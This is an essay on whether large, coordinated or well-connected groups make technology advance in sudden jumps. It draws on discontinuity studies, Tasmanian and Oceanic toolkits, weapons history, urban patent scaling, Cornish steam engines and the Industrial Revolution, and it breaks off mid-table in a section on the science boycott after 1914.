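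Hand-picked cases can't provide a success rate, whether they are failures or successes. The smooth trends in the AI Impacts collection make a fairer comparison, because the researchers mostly chose trends they thought might contain jumps. For example, thousands of physicists from many countries share the largest particle accelerators, yet neither particle energy nor collision energy has ever moved more than ten years ahead of its trend.

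Nobody has counted all the large coordinated programmes of the last century. If there were 30, the two successes, the bomb and the missile, would give a success rate of about 7%, and if there were 300, less than 1%. A fair test would also need the success rates of small groups and of programmes that were equally expensive but badly organised. So the ten events show that a jump doesn't require a large organisation, but not how far better coordination improves the odds.

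### How common are jumps?

About 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts collection contain a large, robust discontinuity. Because of how the researchers chose the trends, this is closer to an upper bound than an average for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

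He classed 12 of the jumps (24% of the sample) as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and PCR (a way of copying DNA). He guessed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules.

| | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a large, robust jump | 32% of trends | about 8% of technologies |
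| Chance per year, among those that jump | 0.2% | about 1% |
| Chance per year, overall | 0.1% | about 0.1% |

Sempere's rate is therefore higher only per year, and only among technologies that jump. It is higher mainly because he started counting later than AI Impacts, which includes long early periods in which little changed and few records survive. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, many centuries ago for aviation or printing, the average wait for a jump was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year.

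He made his judgements quickly and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Still, his list shows the same mix of causes as the shorter one. States led the development of nuclear weapons, radar, spaceflight and much of rocketry. Individuals or small teams made the main advances in aviation, printing, PCR and cheap aluminium. He attributes the speed of wartime radar development to "massive, parallel, state funding", which again combines money with organisation.

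Researchers at Google DeepMind use the low base rate of jumps in planning for advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI abilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. To support this, it cites AI Impacts, but not Sempere, for the claim that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard to improve the same thing.

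The historical record supports only part of that claim. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) described the base rate of jumps across all technologies as extremely low, but by 2020 Grace had found them more common than she expected. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend. She did find far more jumps in side features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. But she left open whether greater effort makes a trend smoother, which is the part of the claim that matters most for AI.

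DeepMind's reasoning also bears on the coordination hypothesis. When thousands of people work towards one goal, they divide it into many smaller problems. Suppose overall progress is the sum of 100 equal lines of research, and one of them makes a century of progress in a year. The total then advances by only about two years. If every part has to work, the other 99 still limit overall progress after a breakthrough in one. Either way, dividing the work makes overall progress steadier and jumps less likely. The bomb could be an exception because a half-finished one was useless.

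The DeepMind assumption relates progress to inputs, not to dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that progress could speed up very suddenly if AI systems take over much of the research, because the amount of research effort would itself surge. Whether better coordination would count as a jump depends on how people measure effort. If they count researchers, organising the same number of them better would produce a jump in results for the same input. If they count useful work, the improvement would count as extra input, so there would be no jump.

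## Do larger and better-connected populations develop better technology?

Comparing whole societies tests the effect of coordination better than studying the atomic bomb or the intercontinental missile does, because peoples with similar climates and resources sometimes differed greatly in how many others they could learn from.

Tasmania, one of the isolated regions in Kremer's comparison, is an extreme case. When Europeans began arriving in the 18th century, its people had the simplest technology of any society known at the time, with about 24 kinds of item. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Earlier Tasmanians also had more kinds of item, including bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, the layers from 7,000 years ago contain one bone tool for every three stone tools. In layers from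 4,000 years ago the ratio is one to 15, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared.

### How isolation could erode a skill

Tasmania lost contact with Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this isolation could explain the losses. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up somewhat worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them surpasses the old master and becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

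Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how widely the learners' results vary, and ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Skill holds steady when the gain exactly offsets the loss, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The skill improves if there are more learners than this and decays if there are fewer. The ratio α/β is high for skills that are hard to copy. The table uses Henrich's example of a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000, with invented values for α/β.

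| Skill | α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | 5 | about 80 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| Hard to copy | 8 | about 1,700 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| Very hard to copy | 10 | about 12,400 | −1.1β | −2.5β |

After the same drop in numbers, the easy skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the hard one starts to decay. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools vanished. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill, out of a population of about 4,000.

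N is the number of people in contact with one another, which can differ from the number living in a place. The Tiwi, of two islands off northern Australia, numbered about 5,500 but had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for last place. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder climate than the Tasmanians and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, nets and barbed spears. They were also at least twice as numerous and had kept in touch with the continent to their north. The comparison with Tierra del Fuego makes it less likely that a harsh climate explains Tasmania's simple tools, but it can't separate the effect of a larger population from that of outside contact.

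Under this model, extra learners bring quickly diminishing returns. The rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of N, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 adds as much to it as going from one million to two million. In Kremer's model, by contrast, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. Crossing Henrich's threshold turns slow improvement into slow decay, or the reverse, so it doesn't produce a sudden jump, and the Tasmanian losses took thousands of years.

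### Toolkits on islands and continents

Pacific islands offer a better test than Tasmania because there are more of them. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which counted as 16.

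Among ten societies, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A population ten times as large tended to have slightly less than twice as many kinds. The correlation is strong (about 0.8) and holds when Hawaii, by far the largest society, is excluded.

Contact between islands also seemed to help. Four of the five societies with frequent outside contact had more kinds of tool than their population would predict, and four of the five with little contact had fewer. This is what we would expect if contact mattered independently of population size, but with only ten societies, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to contact about one time in ten.

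Studies on the continents give mixed results. In a sample of 40 small farming and herding societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortages did not explain the pattern. Among North American hunter-gatherers, however, *Tool use as adaptation*, by the same research group, found that this risk predicted toolkits better than population did. People who would go hungry after a failed hunt may make more specialised tools, however many neighbours they have.

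### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They first objected that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, population size had no effect on skill.

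Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already allowed for this. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the equation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

If p is one tenth, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical number of learners stays the same. The effect disappears only if p is exactly zero. They also cite field studies in which children learn first from their parents and later from more successful people, particularly when skill varies widely. This is a good answer to the first objection.

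Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether lost skill leads to simpler tools. Suppose a village catches 100 fish a day with nets, then disease kills some of its members and the less skilled survivors catch only 90. For Henrich's argument to hold, the survivors must give up nets for something easier. But a smaller village needs fewer fish, and its people could practise more, trade more or store more food. The reply addresses this objection less fully, which leaves a weaker link between the equation and the tools archaeologists find.

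How much population matters also depends on the definition of complexity. Henrich considers a tool complex if it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defines complexity by how much a tool's parts depend on one another, and finds that population then matters much less.

The Tasmanian evidence is disputed. An archaeological review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* argues that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) adds that no data show that modern human behaviour emerged while populations were growing.

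Henrich and colleagues give a general reply to the negative findings: those studies used census figures, but the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which can be much larger where neighbouring groups mix. The distinction is sound, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any small group with good tools might have had unrecorded contacts. If census size predicts tools only where it matches the number of people in contact, the theory also depends on connections as much as on the number of people.

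### Why partial contact can beat full contact

Unlike archaeologists, experimenters can control both group size and contact. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had been taught, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

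In a second experiment, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the group at six people and varied only the contact between members. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks and thinking, describes how participants tried to discover three successive levels of virtual chemical compounds. Some groups worked together throughout, while others worked in three pairs and swapped members twice. The partly connected groups got further, reaching complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

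This happens because people copy success. Suppose there are two promising lines of research, A and B, and the best product needs a component from each. In a fully connected group of six, somebody makes progress on A first, the other five switch to A, and nobody develops B. If the six instead work in three isolated pairs, and each pair chooses a line at random, there is only a one in four chance that all three choose the same line. Otherwise, the group develops both lines, and the pairs can combine the components when they later exchange members.

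Real communities sometimes have this structure. Hunter-gatherers often live in small camps of related families and visit other camps frequently. Migliano and colleagues (2020) used wearable sensors to record who spent time with whom among the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines. They then simulated the spread and combination of new plant medicines across the recorded network. Inventions accumulated faster there than in a network where everyone was connected to everyone else. Because the inventions were simulated, this is evidence about what such a network could do. Knowledge can also be spread across a community. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but no one in the study knew all of them.

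Contact can also give people more information than they can absorb. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet flight distance improved over successive generations of participants only when each person saw a single plane. Even then, it improved about as much as when people worked alone. The results suggest that seeing several planes at once overloaded people's memory. The experiment varied the number of examples each person had to study, not the number of inventors, so it is more relevant to information overload than to population size.

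Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens after a group has combined its separate discoveries. Frequent contact may be best for spreading a finished design, and occasional contact for finding a new one. If so, the ideal amount of contact would change as the work went on.

### Ten thousand years of weapons

Weapons are a good subject for long comparisons because armies leave durable remains and a state that falls behind its enemies may not survive. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat, the database of past societies that Shin and colleagues also used, to follow 373 polities in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years. They recorded the presence or absence of 46 military technologies, including types of metal, armour, missile and fortification, and combined them into one index. They then asked which conditions in one century predicted a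 region's index in the next, given the level it had already reached.

| Condition | How Turchin and colleagues measured it | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | Spread of ironworking and mounted warfare | 0.047 |
| World population | Logarithm of the global total | 0.039 |
| Cultural ties | Languages shared with advanced regions | 0.037 |
| Contact between regions | Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
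| Farm productivity | Yield of the main crop per hectare | 0.020 |
| Size of the state | Population, territory, largest settlement, levels of hierarchy | none found |
| Administration | Government, infrastructure, records, money | none found |

The last two rows are the most surprising. Large, well-administered states usually had advanced weapons, but their size and administration did not predict later advances. Turchin and colleagues conclude that a state's technology depended mainly on the network of trade and rivalry around it. Arabia, for instance, had only small polities around AD 300, when it adopted much of the military equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia as its links with the Persian and Roman trading systems grew.

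The evidence for the coordination hypothesis is mixed. Contact between societies predicted technological advances while the resources of any one state did not, which somewhat supports the claim that connections matter more than wealth. But administration is also a form of coordination, and it made no detectable difference to technological advances.

The measures of population and contact are also crude. World population has the same value for every region in a given century, so the analysis can't separate its effect from that of anything else that was rising worldwide. Closeness to the Silk Routes measures location, not how often people met. The leading regions mostly lay just south of the Eurasian steppe, where mounted archers were a constant threat. People there may have improved their armour because their enemies had better bows, without any sharing of work. The index counts the technologies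 a society used, so it doesn't distinguish between invention, imitation and conquest.

The leading regions advanced at an almost linear pace after the fourth millennium BC. Others lagged, then caught up quickly. A historian looking only at one of these latecomers would see a leap, but much of the new equipment already existed elsewhere. The steady pace of the leaders is only weak evidence against acceleration, because an index of 46 preselected technologies has a ceiling and does not measure how much better each new weapon was.

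### Patents and the size of cities

Modern cities allow a more direct count of inventions. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is a city's population, Y is the quantity of interest, such as patents or wages, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much Y. For new patents in 331 American metropolitan areas in 2001, β was 1.27, so a city twice as large had about 2.4 times as many patents, or roughly 20% more per person. This looks like the more-than-proportional effect that the coordination hypothesis requires.

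But the number of inventors rose almost as steeply, with a β of 1.25, so patents per inventor were nearly constant. In a city ten times as large, each inventor had only about 5% more patents, a difference within the margin of error. Large cities had more patents per person mainly because a larger share of their people were inventors. Living in a large city may have led more people to become inventors, or inventors may have moved there from smaller places. If they moved, the country as a whole may not have gained any patents.

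Bettencourt and colleagues then used the formula to model a city's growth. A city spends its resources on maintaining its present population and adding to it, so

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

where R is the cost of maintaining one person for a year and E is the cost of adding one. If β is below 1, growth slows and the population levels off. If β is above 1 and the city starts with more resources than it needs for upkeep, each increase in size leaves more to spare per person, and growth leads to a singularity.

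Real resources run out before the singularity, and the model then predicts stagnation and collapse. To avoid this, a city needs a major innovation that changes the model's constants and starts a new cycle of growth. Each cycle begins with a larger population, so it reaches its singularity sooner. Bettencourt and colleagues put the time to the singularity at roughly 50 years for a city of one million. With β at 1.15, it would be about 35 years for a city of ten million. They found similar cycles in New York's history, with periods of accelerating growth that became shorter over time.

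This is one of the few models in which repeated large innovations accompany growing contact. It shows when a city would need an innovation, but it assumes the resets and doesn't explain why an innovation would arrive. The equation would apply just as well to a city that failed to innovate. New York's population also depended heavily on migration, so its bursts of growth don't measure invention.

Later researchers have also questioned the exponents. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed American data on output and income and found that other curves, including a logarithmic one, fitted as well as the power law. City size explained little of the variation in output and income per person. Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways. They found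 that most measures rose in proportion to population. For the rest, the exponent depended heavily on where the boundaries were drawn.

The growth model is especially sensitive to this, because a small change in β around 1 determines whether it has a singularity. The model also applies an exponent estimated from many cities in one year to a single city over many years. Scaling across cities may differ from scaling within one city over time, and *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* examines this problem.

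### How the links are arranged

More people and more contact usually help a group keep difficult skills, but extra contact can reduce the variety that new combinations need. Two populations with the same size and the same average number of contacts can also differ in how well they preserve variety, depending on how their links are arranged. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calculates how many evenly mixed people would produce the same amount of random cultural change as a given network. Adding links at random does not change this number. Networks in which a few people have most of the links tend to lower it, while tight clusters joined by a few long-distance links tend to raise it.

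One simulation, in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, does produce a sharp change. Simulated people with few contacts practise many skills, none of them very well. When the average passes about five links per person, proficiency rises suddenly because many people are learning and improving the same few skills. The variety of skills falls at the same time. A society that crossed this threshold might quickly get much better at making boats, for example, but become less likely to combine boats with another technology.

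The field evidence is too coarse to reveal a threshold like this. Ten island societies are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual increase, and Turchin and colleagues' data points are a century apart. The island data do show that Hawaii, with 250 times as many people as Malekula, had only five or six times as many kinds of fishing tool.

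## Did wealth or cooperation among skilled people bring on the Industrial Revolution?

Cornwall, a mining district in the far south-west of England, left a much more detailed record of technical progress than the Pacific islands or the armies of past states did. From 1811 its mine managers published monthly figures on the performance of their steam engines, and rival engineers copied what worked.

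The economist Robert Allen named this kind of progress in *Collective invention* (1983). In collective invention, competing firms openly share their designs and results, and each builds on the others' improvements. Allen's example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a new blast furnace design lowered one firm's costs, other firms learned the details and took the change a little further. The firms spent little on research, yet their furnaces grew steadily taller and hotter and burned less fuel. Bessen and Nuvolari report growing evidence that such sharing between inventors is "not at all exceptional".

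### The Cornish engines

Cornwall's copper and tin mines flooded easily, and the coal for their pumping engines had to come by sea from Wales. Mine owners therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal (roughly 40 kilograms).

Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) follows these engines from the 1770s. In 1769, James Watt had patented an improvement that greatly reduced the coal an engine needed. His firm put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, and charged the owners a third of what they saved on fuel. The patent was so broad that the firm could block other people's improvements. For example, Jonathan Hornblower developed an engine with two cylinders in 1781, but Watt's firm obstructed his efforts to perfect it.

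Watt's patent expired in 1800. Mine owners saved money as a result, but they neglected their engines for the next eleven years. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed each engine's design, operating methods and duty. At about the same time, the engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure version of Watt's engine and let others copy it.

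| Date | Engines | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Best engine before Watt | 9.45 |
| Late 1770s | Watt's early engines | 18 |
| By 1800 | Watt's mature design | 26 |
| 1821 | Cornish engines | average 28, best 47 |
| About 1844 | Cornish engines | average over 50, best over 100 |

The mines had unusual reasons to cooperate. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained from better engines across the district. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a high figure in the *Reporter* helped an engineer win his next job.

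Engineers also largely stopped taking out patents. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers led the country in steam engineering. This custom could keep mines from using good engines. An engine that James Sims patented in 1841 achieved the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but most mines avoided it because of the patent.

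### Did sharing cause the gain?

The best evidence that sharing mattered comes from the years 1800 to 1811. Watt could no longer block improvements, and coal still had to come from Wales, yet the mine owners let their engines deteriorate. Duty, the work an engine did per bushel of coal, began to rise steadily only after the engine reports started in 1811.

But Trevithick's design arrived at almost the same time as the reports, and its high-pressure steam would have saved some coal even if every engineer had worked alone. Copper mining was also expanding, so engineers had more new engines to try ideas on. After the 1850s the mines went into recession and average duty slowly fell, although the *Reporter* kept appearing until 1904. Sharing evidently did little without investment, or once engineers had made the easier improvements.

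The reports may also have worked by making engineers compete. An engineer who learned nothing from his rivals' designs still had to try harder once everyone could see his results. He also had a reason to exaggerate them. In 1838 one critic, G. H. Palmer, accused the Cornish of doing so because he had calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, but his calculation rested on a mistaken theory of heat.

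Sharing was also not obviously much faster than development by a single firm. Watt's firm raised the best duty from 9.45 million to 26 million in less than 30 years, and the Cornish engineers then took just over 30 years to raise it to more than 100 million.

Still, sharing results suited the problem, because no theory of the time could predict how a change in the boiler, valves or steam pressure would affect the whole engine. Engineers had to proceed by trial and error, and results from the whole district showed them which changes were worth pursuing. The engineers also never settled completely on one design, which preserved some of the variety that helped the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

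Elsewhere in Britain, people had much less reason to cooperate over fuel. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, note that the Cornish fuel savings were widely discussed at once, but few places outside Cornwall adopted the new engine. In northern textile districts, most mills kept Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. Several people proposed a similar reporting scheme there, without success. The price of coal therefore helps explain why people coordinated in Cornwall but not in the textile districts.

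### High wages and cheap coal

Allen also proposed the best-known economic explanation of the Industrial Revolution as a whole. According to the summary in *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, his *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* argues that people adopted major inventions when and where prices made them a good investment. British wages were high compared with the cost of coal and machinery, so using more coal and machinery to save labour became profitable in Britain first.

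An invented example shows the logic and its weak point. A machine that costs £8 a year and replaces one English worker earning £10 is worth buying. It isn't worth buying in France, where a worker earns £6. But if the French worker produces only 60% as much as the English one, the same output costs £10 in wages in both countries, and the machine is worth buying in France too.

Several historians think the second case is closer to the truth. *The Last Crusade*, a review of this debate, describes work by Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda arguing that British workers were better fed and better trained than French ones, and cost less per unit produced. Other researchers have found evidence that Allen's wage figures are wrong. Only 3.7% of British patentees said they wanted to save labour, though some may have preferred not to say so.

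Mokyr allows that prices may influence what inventors work on, but not how much they invent. The Cornish case fits this view, since coal was expensive for decades before the engineers had much success in saving it.

### The supply of skilled mechanics

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared several explanations statistically across England's counties and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little.

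In the working-paper version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) model the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 in each of 41 counties. No census recorded skills before industrialisation, so they used the 1851 census to find men aged 60 or over who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, most of whom would have begun their training around the 1790s. Skills, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together account for about 70% of the variation between counties. With the other factors held constant, 10% more mechanics went with a textile share about 21% higher, and 10% higher wages went with a share about 44% lower.

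Gloucestershire, for instance, dominated English wool production in the mid-18th century but had few mechanics, and it lost the industry to West Yorkshire, which had many. Between the 1760s and 1830s, wages rose by 80% to 90% in the industrialising counties but by only 15% to 25% in the agricultural ones. Within England, mechanised industry grew in poorer places with skilled workers, and those places became richer afterwards. This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that wealth came first.

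It doesn't refute Allen, though, because his theory compares Britain with other countries. British wages could have made machines worthwhile, and manufacturers could then have put them where British labour was cheapest.

*The Last Crusade* also points out that industrialisation was well under way by the 1790s, so textile mills may have attracted or trained the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues estimated earlier skills from the fees for watchmaking apprenticeships between 1750 and 1780, reasoning that fees would be lower where many masters competed for apprentices. The estimated effect of skills became about 50% larger, but the number of masters could reflect early industry or overseas trade. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue that Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, created much of the demand for skilled workers near ports such as Liverpool. *The Wheels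 of Change* (2022) focuses on the millwrights who built water wheels and gearing. Its measure, the number of apprentices in tax registers from 1710 to 1750, is less exposed to the timing problem.

In metalworking, the skills measure added no predictive power once Kelly and colleagues accounted for coal, market access and the location of the old metalworking centres.

The main limitation for the coordination hypothesis is that a count of a county's mechanics doesn't measure how well they worked together. Other evidence suggests that different trades combined their skills. John Wyke, a Liverpool clockmaker, supplied tools to Watt and the potter Josiah Wedgwood. Cotton mills recruited watchmakers to make their gears, and insurers listed textile machinery as "clockmaker's work". In one mill in 1799, this machinery was worth £950, compared with £350 for the equipment that supplied power.

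Without these supporting trades, an invention could go undeveloped, as one did in France. Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe with a sliding tool holder there around 1750, four decades before similar machines appeared in Britain and the United States. Such lathes later became essential for making precise metal parts.

### Networks of useful knowledge

Mokyr has long argued that ideas mattered as well as skills. In his account, 18th-century Europeans increasingly believed they could improve material life by gathering and applying technical knowledge. Britain was not much better than its neighbours at inventing, but Mokyr (2021) argues that its most skilled workers were more competent, mainly because of its apprenticeship system. Kelly and Ó Gráda's *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* identifies people who linked scholars with craftsmen: mathematics teachers, textbook writers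 and instrument makers, who served navigators, gunners and surveyors.

Two studies outside Britain measure such networks more directly. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) used a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work of the mid-18th century, in 193 French cities. They used subscribers per person to measure the local knowledge elite. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster once France began to industrialise. Literacy was higher in more developed places but didn't predict later growth. The paper also combines British patents with a French survey of firms from the 1840s, and shows that the local elite raised productivity in industries where technology was changing quickly.

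This suggests that a few well-informed people mattered more than the average level of schooling. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because people can subscribe to the same book without exchanging ideas. VoxEU's *Knowledge elites enlightenment and industrialisation* also mentions noblemen and administrators among the subscribers, so the measure may partly reflect local wealth or political influence.

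Francesco Cinnirella, Erik Hornung and Julius Koschnick come closer to measuring contact in *Flow of Ideas* (2022). They study economic societies in the German lands, clubs founded from the late 18th century whose members collected, tested and spread useful knowledge. They located about 3,300 members and found that regions with more members later had more patent holders and more exhibitors at world's fairs, as well as more skilled mechanical workers by the mid-19th century. Unlike city growth, patents and exhibits measure invention fairly directly. But the study can't rule out that people founded societies in places that were already more inventive, or becoming so for other reasons.

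### Apprenticeship and guilds

Much craft knowledge could not be learned from a book or at a meeting. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Mokyr model how this knowledge passed from masters to apprentices. Unlike the French and German studies, their paper is mainly theoretical.

In the model, apprentices compare their masters' methods and adopt the best. Masters from the same family probably learned from the same people, so an extra one teaches apprentices little that is new. Unrelated masters offer more variety, so the best method an apprentice sees is likely to be better. De la Croix and colleagues argue that European guilds, associations of craftsmen in the same trade, helped techniques spread beyond families, especially where newly trained workers travelled from town to town. In other regions, people learned mostly within their extended family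 or clan, and they suggest that this difference helps explain Europe's lead.

Yet guilds also had reasons to oppose change. They limited the number of apprentices and excluded outsiders, which protected their members' incomes. In the German lands, ribbon weavers campaigned against a loom that could weave many ribbons at once, and the emperor banned it in 1685. A well-coordinated group can therefore use its coordination to stop an invention.

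By the late 17th century, most English guilds were weak or absent. Kelly and colleagues argue that this let growing trades take on apprentices quickly. About half of English watchmakers never trained through their guild. In Lancashire, the main watchmaking region and later the centre of the cotton industry, the figure was about 80%. English craftsmen kept apprenticeship, which passed on skills, while largely escaping the guilds' limits on entry. The English case suggests that the effect of organisation on invention depends on whether the organisation spreads knowledge or controls it, so more organisation does not always bring more invention.

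### Inventions that came late

The spinning jenny, one of the most famous machines of the 18th century, was a simple wooden device that any competent local carpenter could build. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the new textile machines used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes". If so, neither a shortage of mechanics nor a lack of earlier inventions can explain why the jenny didn't appear centuries sooner. Allen argues that it would not have paid for itself before, but it is also possible that nobody had thought of it.

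Kelly and colleagues accept that the jenny was simple but argue that most later machines were not. Samuel Crompton needed at least six years of experiments to develop his spinning mule of 1779, whose rollers, spindles and moving carriage had to work together. People were discussing threshing machines by the 17th century, but early ones often broke or damaged the grain. Widespread adoption needed skilled metalworkers, machine shops and railways, and came only in the middle of the 19th century. The supply of skills therefore explains the delay of complicated machines much better than the delay of simple ones.

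### Was there a jump in invention?

The name "Industrial Revolution" may be misleading. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022) call the word "revolution" "unhelpful" because it suggests a sudden event, whereas metalworking and other crafts had been advancing since the 17th century. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that productivity across the British economy grew much more slowly than earlier writers had thought, and that the gains were concentrated in a few industries.

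The regional changes were far more abrupt. Within two generations, some of the poorest counties in England had become some of the best paid. In a model by Kelly and colleagues, falling transport costs lead regions to specialise. Skills and technology then reinforce each other, and a region can suddenly move from a low level of both to a high one. Road freight charges did fall gradually, by around 40% between 1750 and 1820. But as with the big push, the location and output of industry can change suddenly without a jump in invention.

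Engine duty is a more direct test. The best engine of 1772 nearly doubled the previous record, so that record must have been about 5 million. If Thomas Newcomen's original engine of 1712 had already reached that level, then by AI Impacts' method Watt's early engines were about 110 years ahead of a linear trend, or about 55 years ahead of a constant percentage trend. The early figures are too rough to make this a robust discontinuity, but it does look like a jump, and it came from one inventor and his firm.

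The Cornish engines, by contrast, improved in small steps. William Pole, an engineer who described them in 1844, found it difficult to say when, how or by whom the improvements had been made. Together, these improvements roughly doubled the best duty in a little over 20 years. This supports the claim that coordination speeds up progress, but not the claim that it causes jumps.

Watt's jump also had little immediate effect on the wider economy. In the early 19th century, British industry still relied mainly on animals, wind and water. Steam power spread widely only after many small improvements had made it cheaper to run.

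## What happens to research when contact between researchers is cut, restored or directed?

Cornish engineers began to share results at about the time that high-pressure steam arrived, so we can't tell from their records how much the sharing achieved by itself. Natural experiments can better separate the effect of contact from other causes, because an outside event, such as a war or a new law, changes contact for some researchers but not for others in similar conditions.

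Simple comparisons between researchers with more and less contact mislead because able people seek one another out. Scientists who cite the most important recent work also tend to write more important papers. But according to a VoxEU article on this pattern, highly productive scientists may mostly cite each other, as the physicists behind quantum theory did in the 1920s and 1930s.

An invented example shows how a natural experiment avoids this problem. A war cuts some researchers off from their foreign contacts, and their output falls from 100 papers to 60. Researchers in the same country who had few foreign contacts go from 100 to 80. Both groups live through the same war and economy, so the first group's output would probably also have fallen to 80 without the loss of contact. The loss of contact then accounts for the drop from 80 to 60, or 25%. This works only if the two groups' output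 would otherwise have changed in the same way.

### The split in science after 1914

Before the First World War, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. When the war began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split by boycotting their former enemies.

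*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Citations to recent research from the enemy side in the First World War fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer work. Citation patterns in neutral countries hardly changed.

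Scientists in some fields had depended far more than others on research from the other side. American biochemists and biologists are the main example. The table shows the origins of the leading research they cited before the war.

| | Enemy countries | Allied countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biochemists | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| US biologists | 6% | 27% | 67% |

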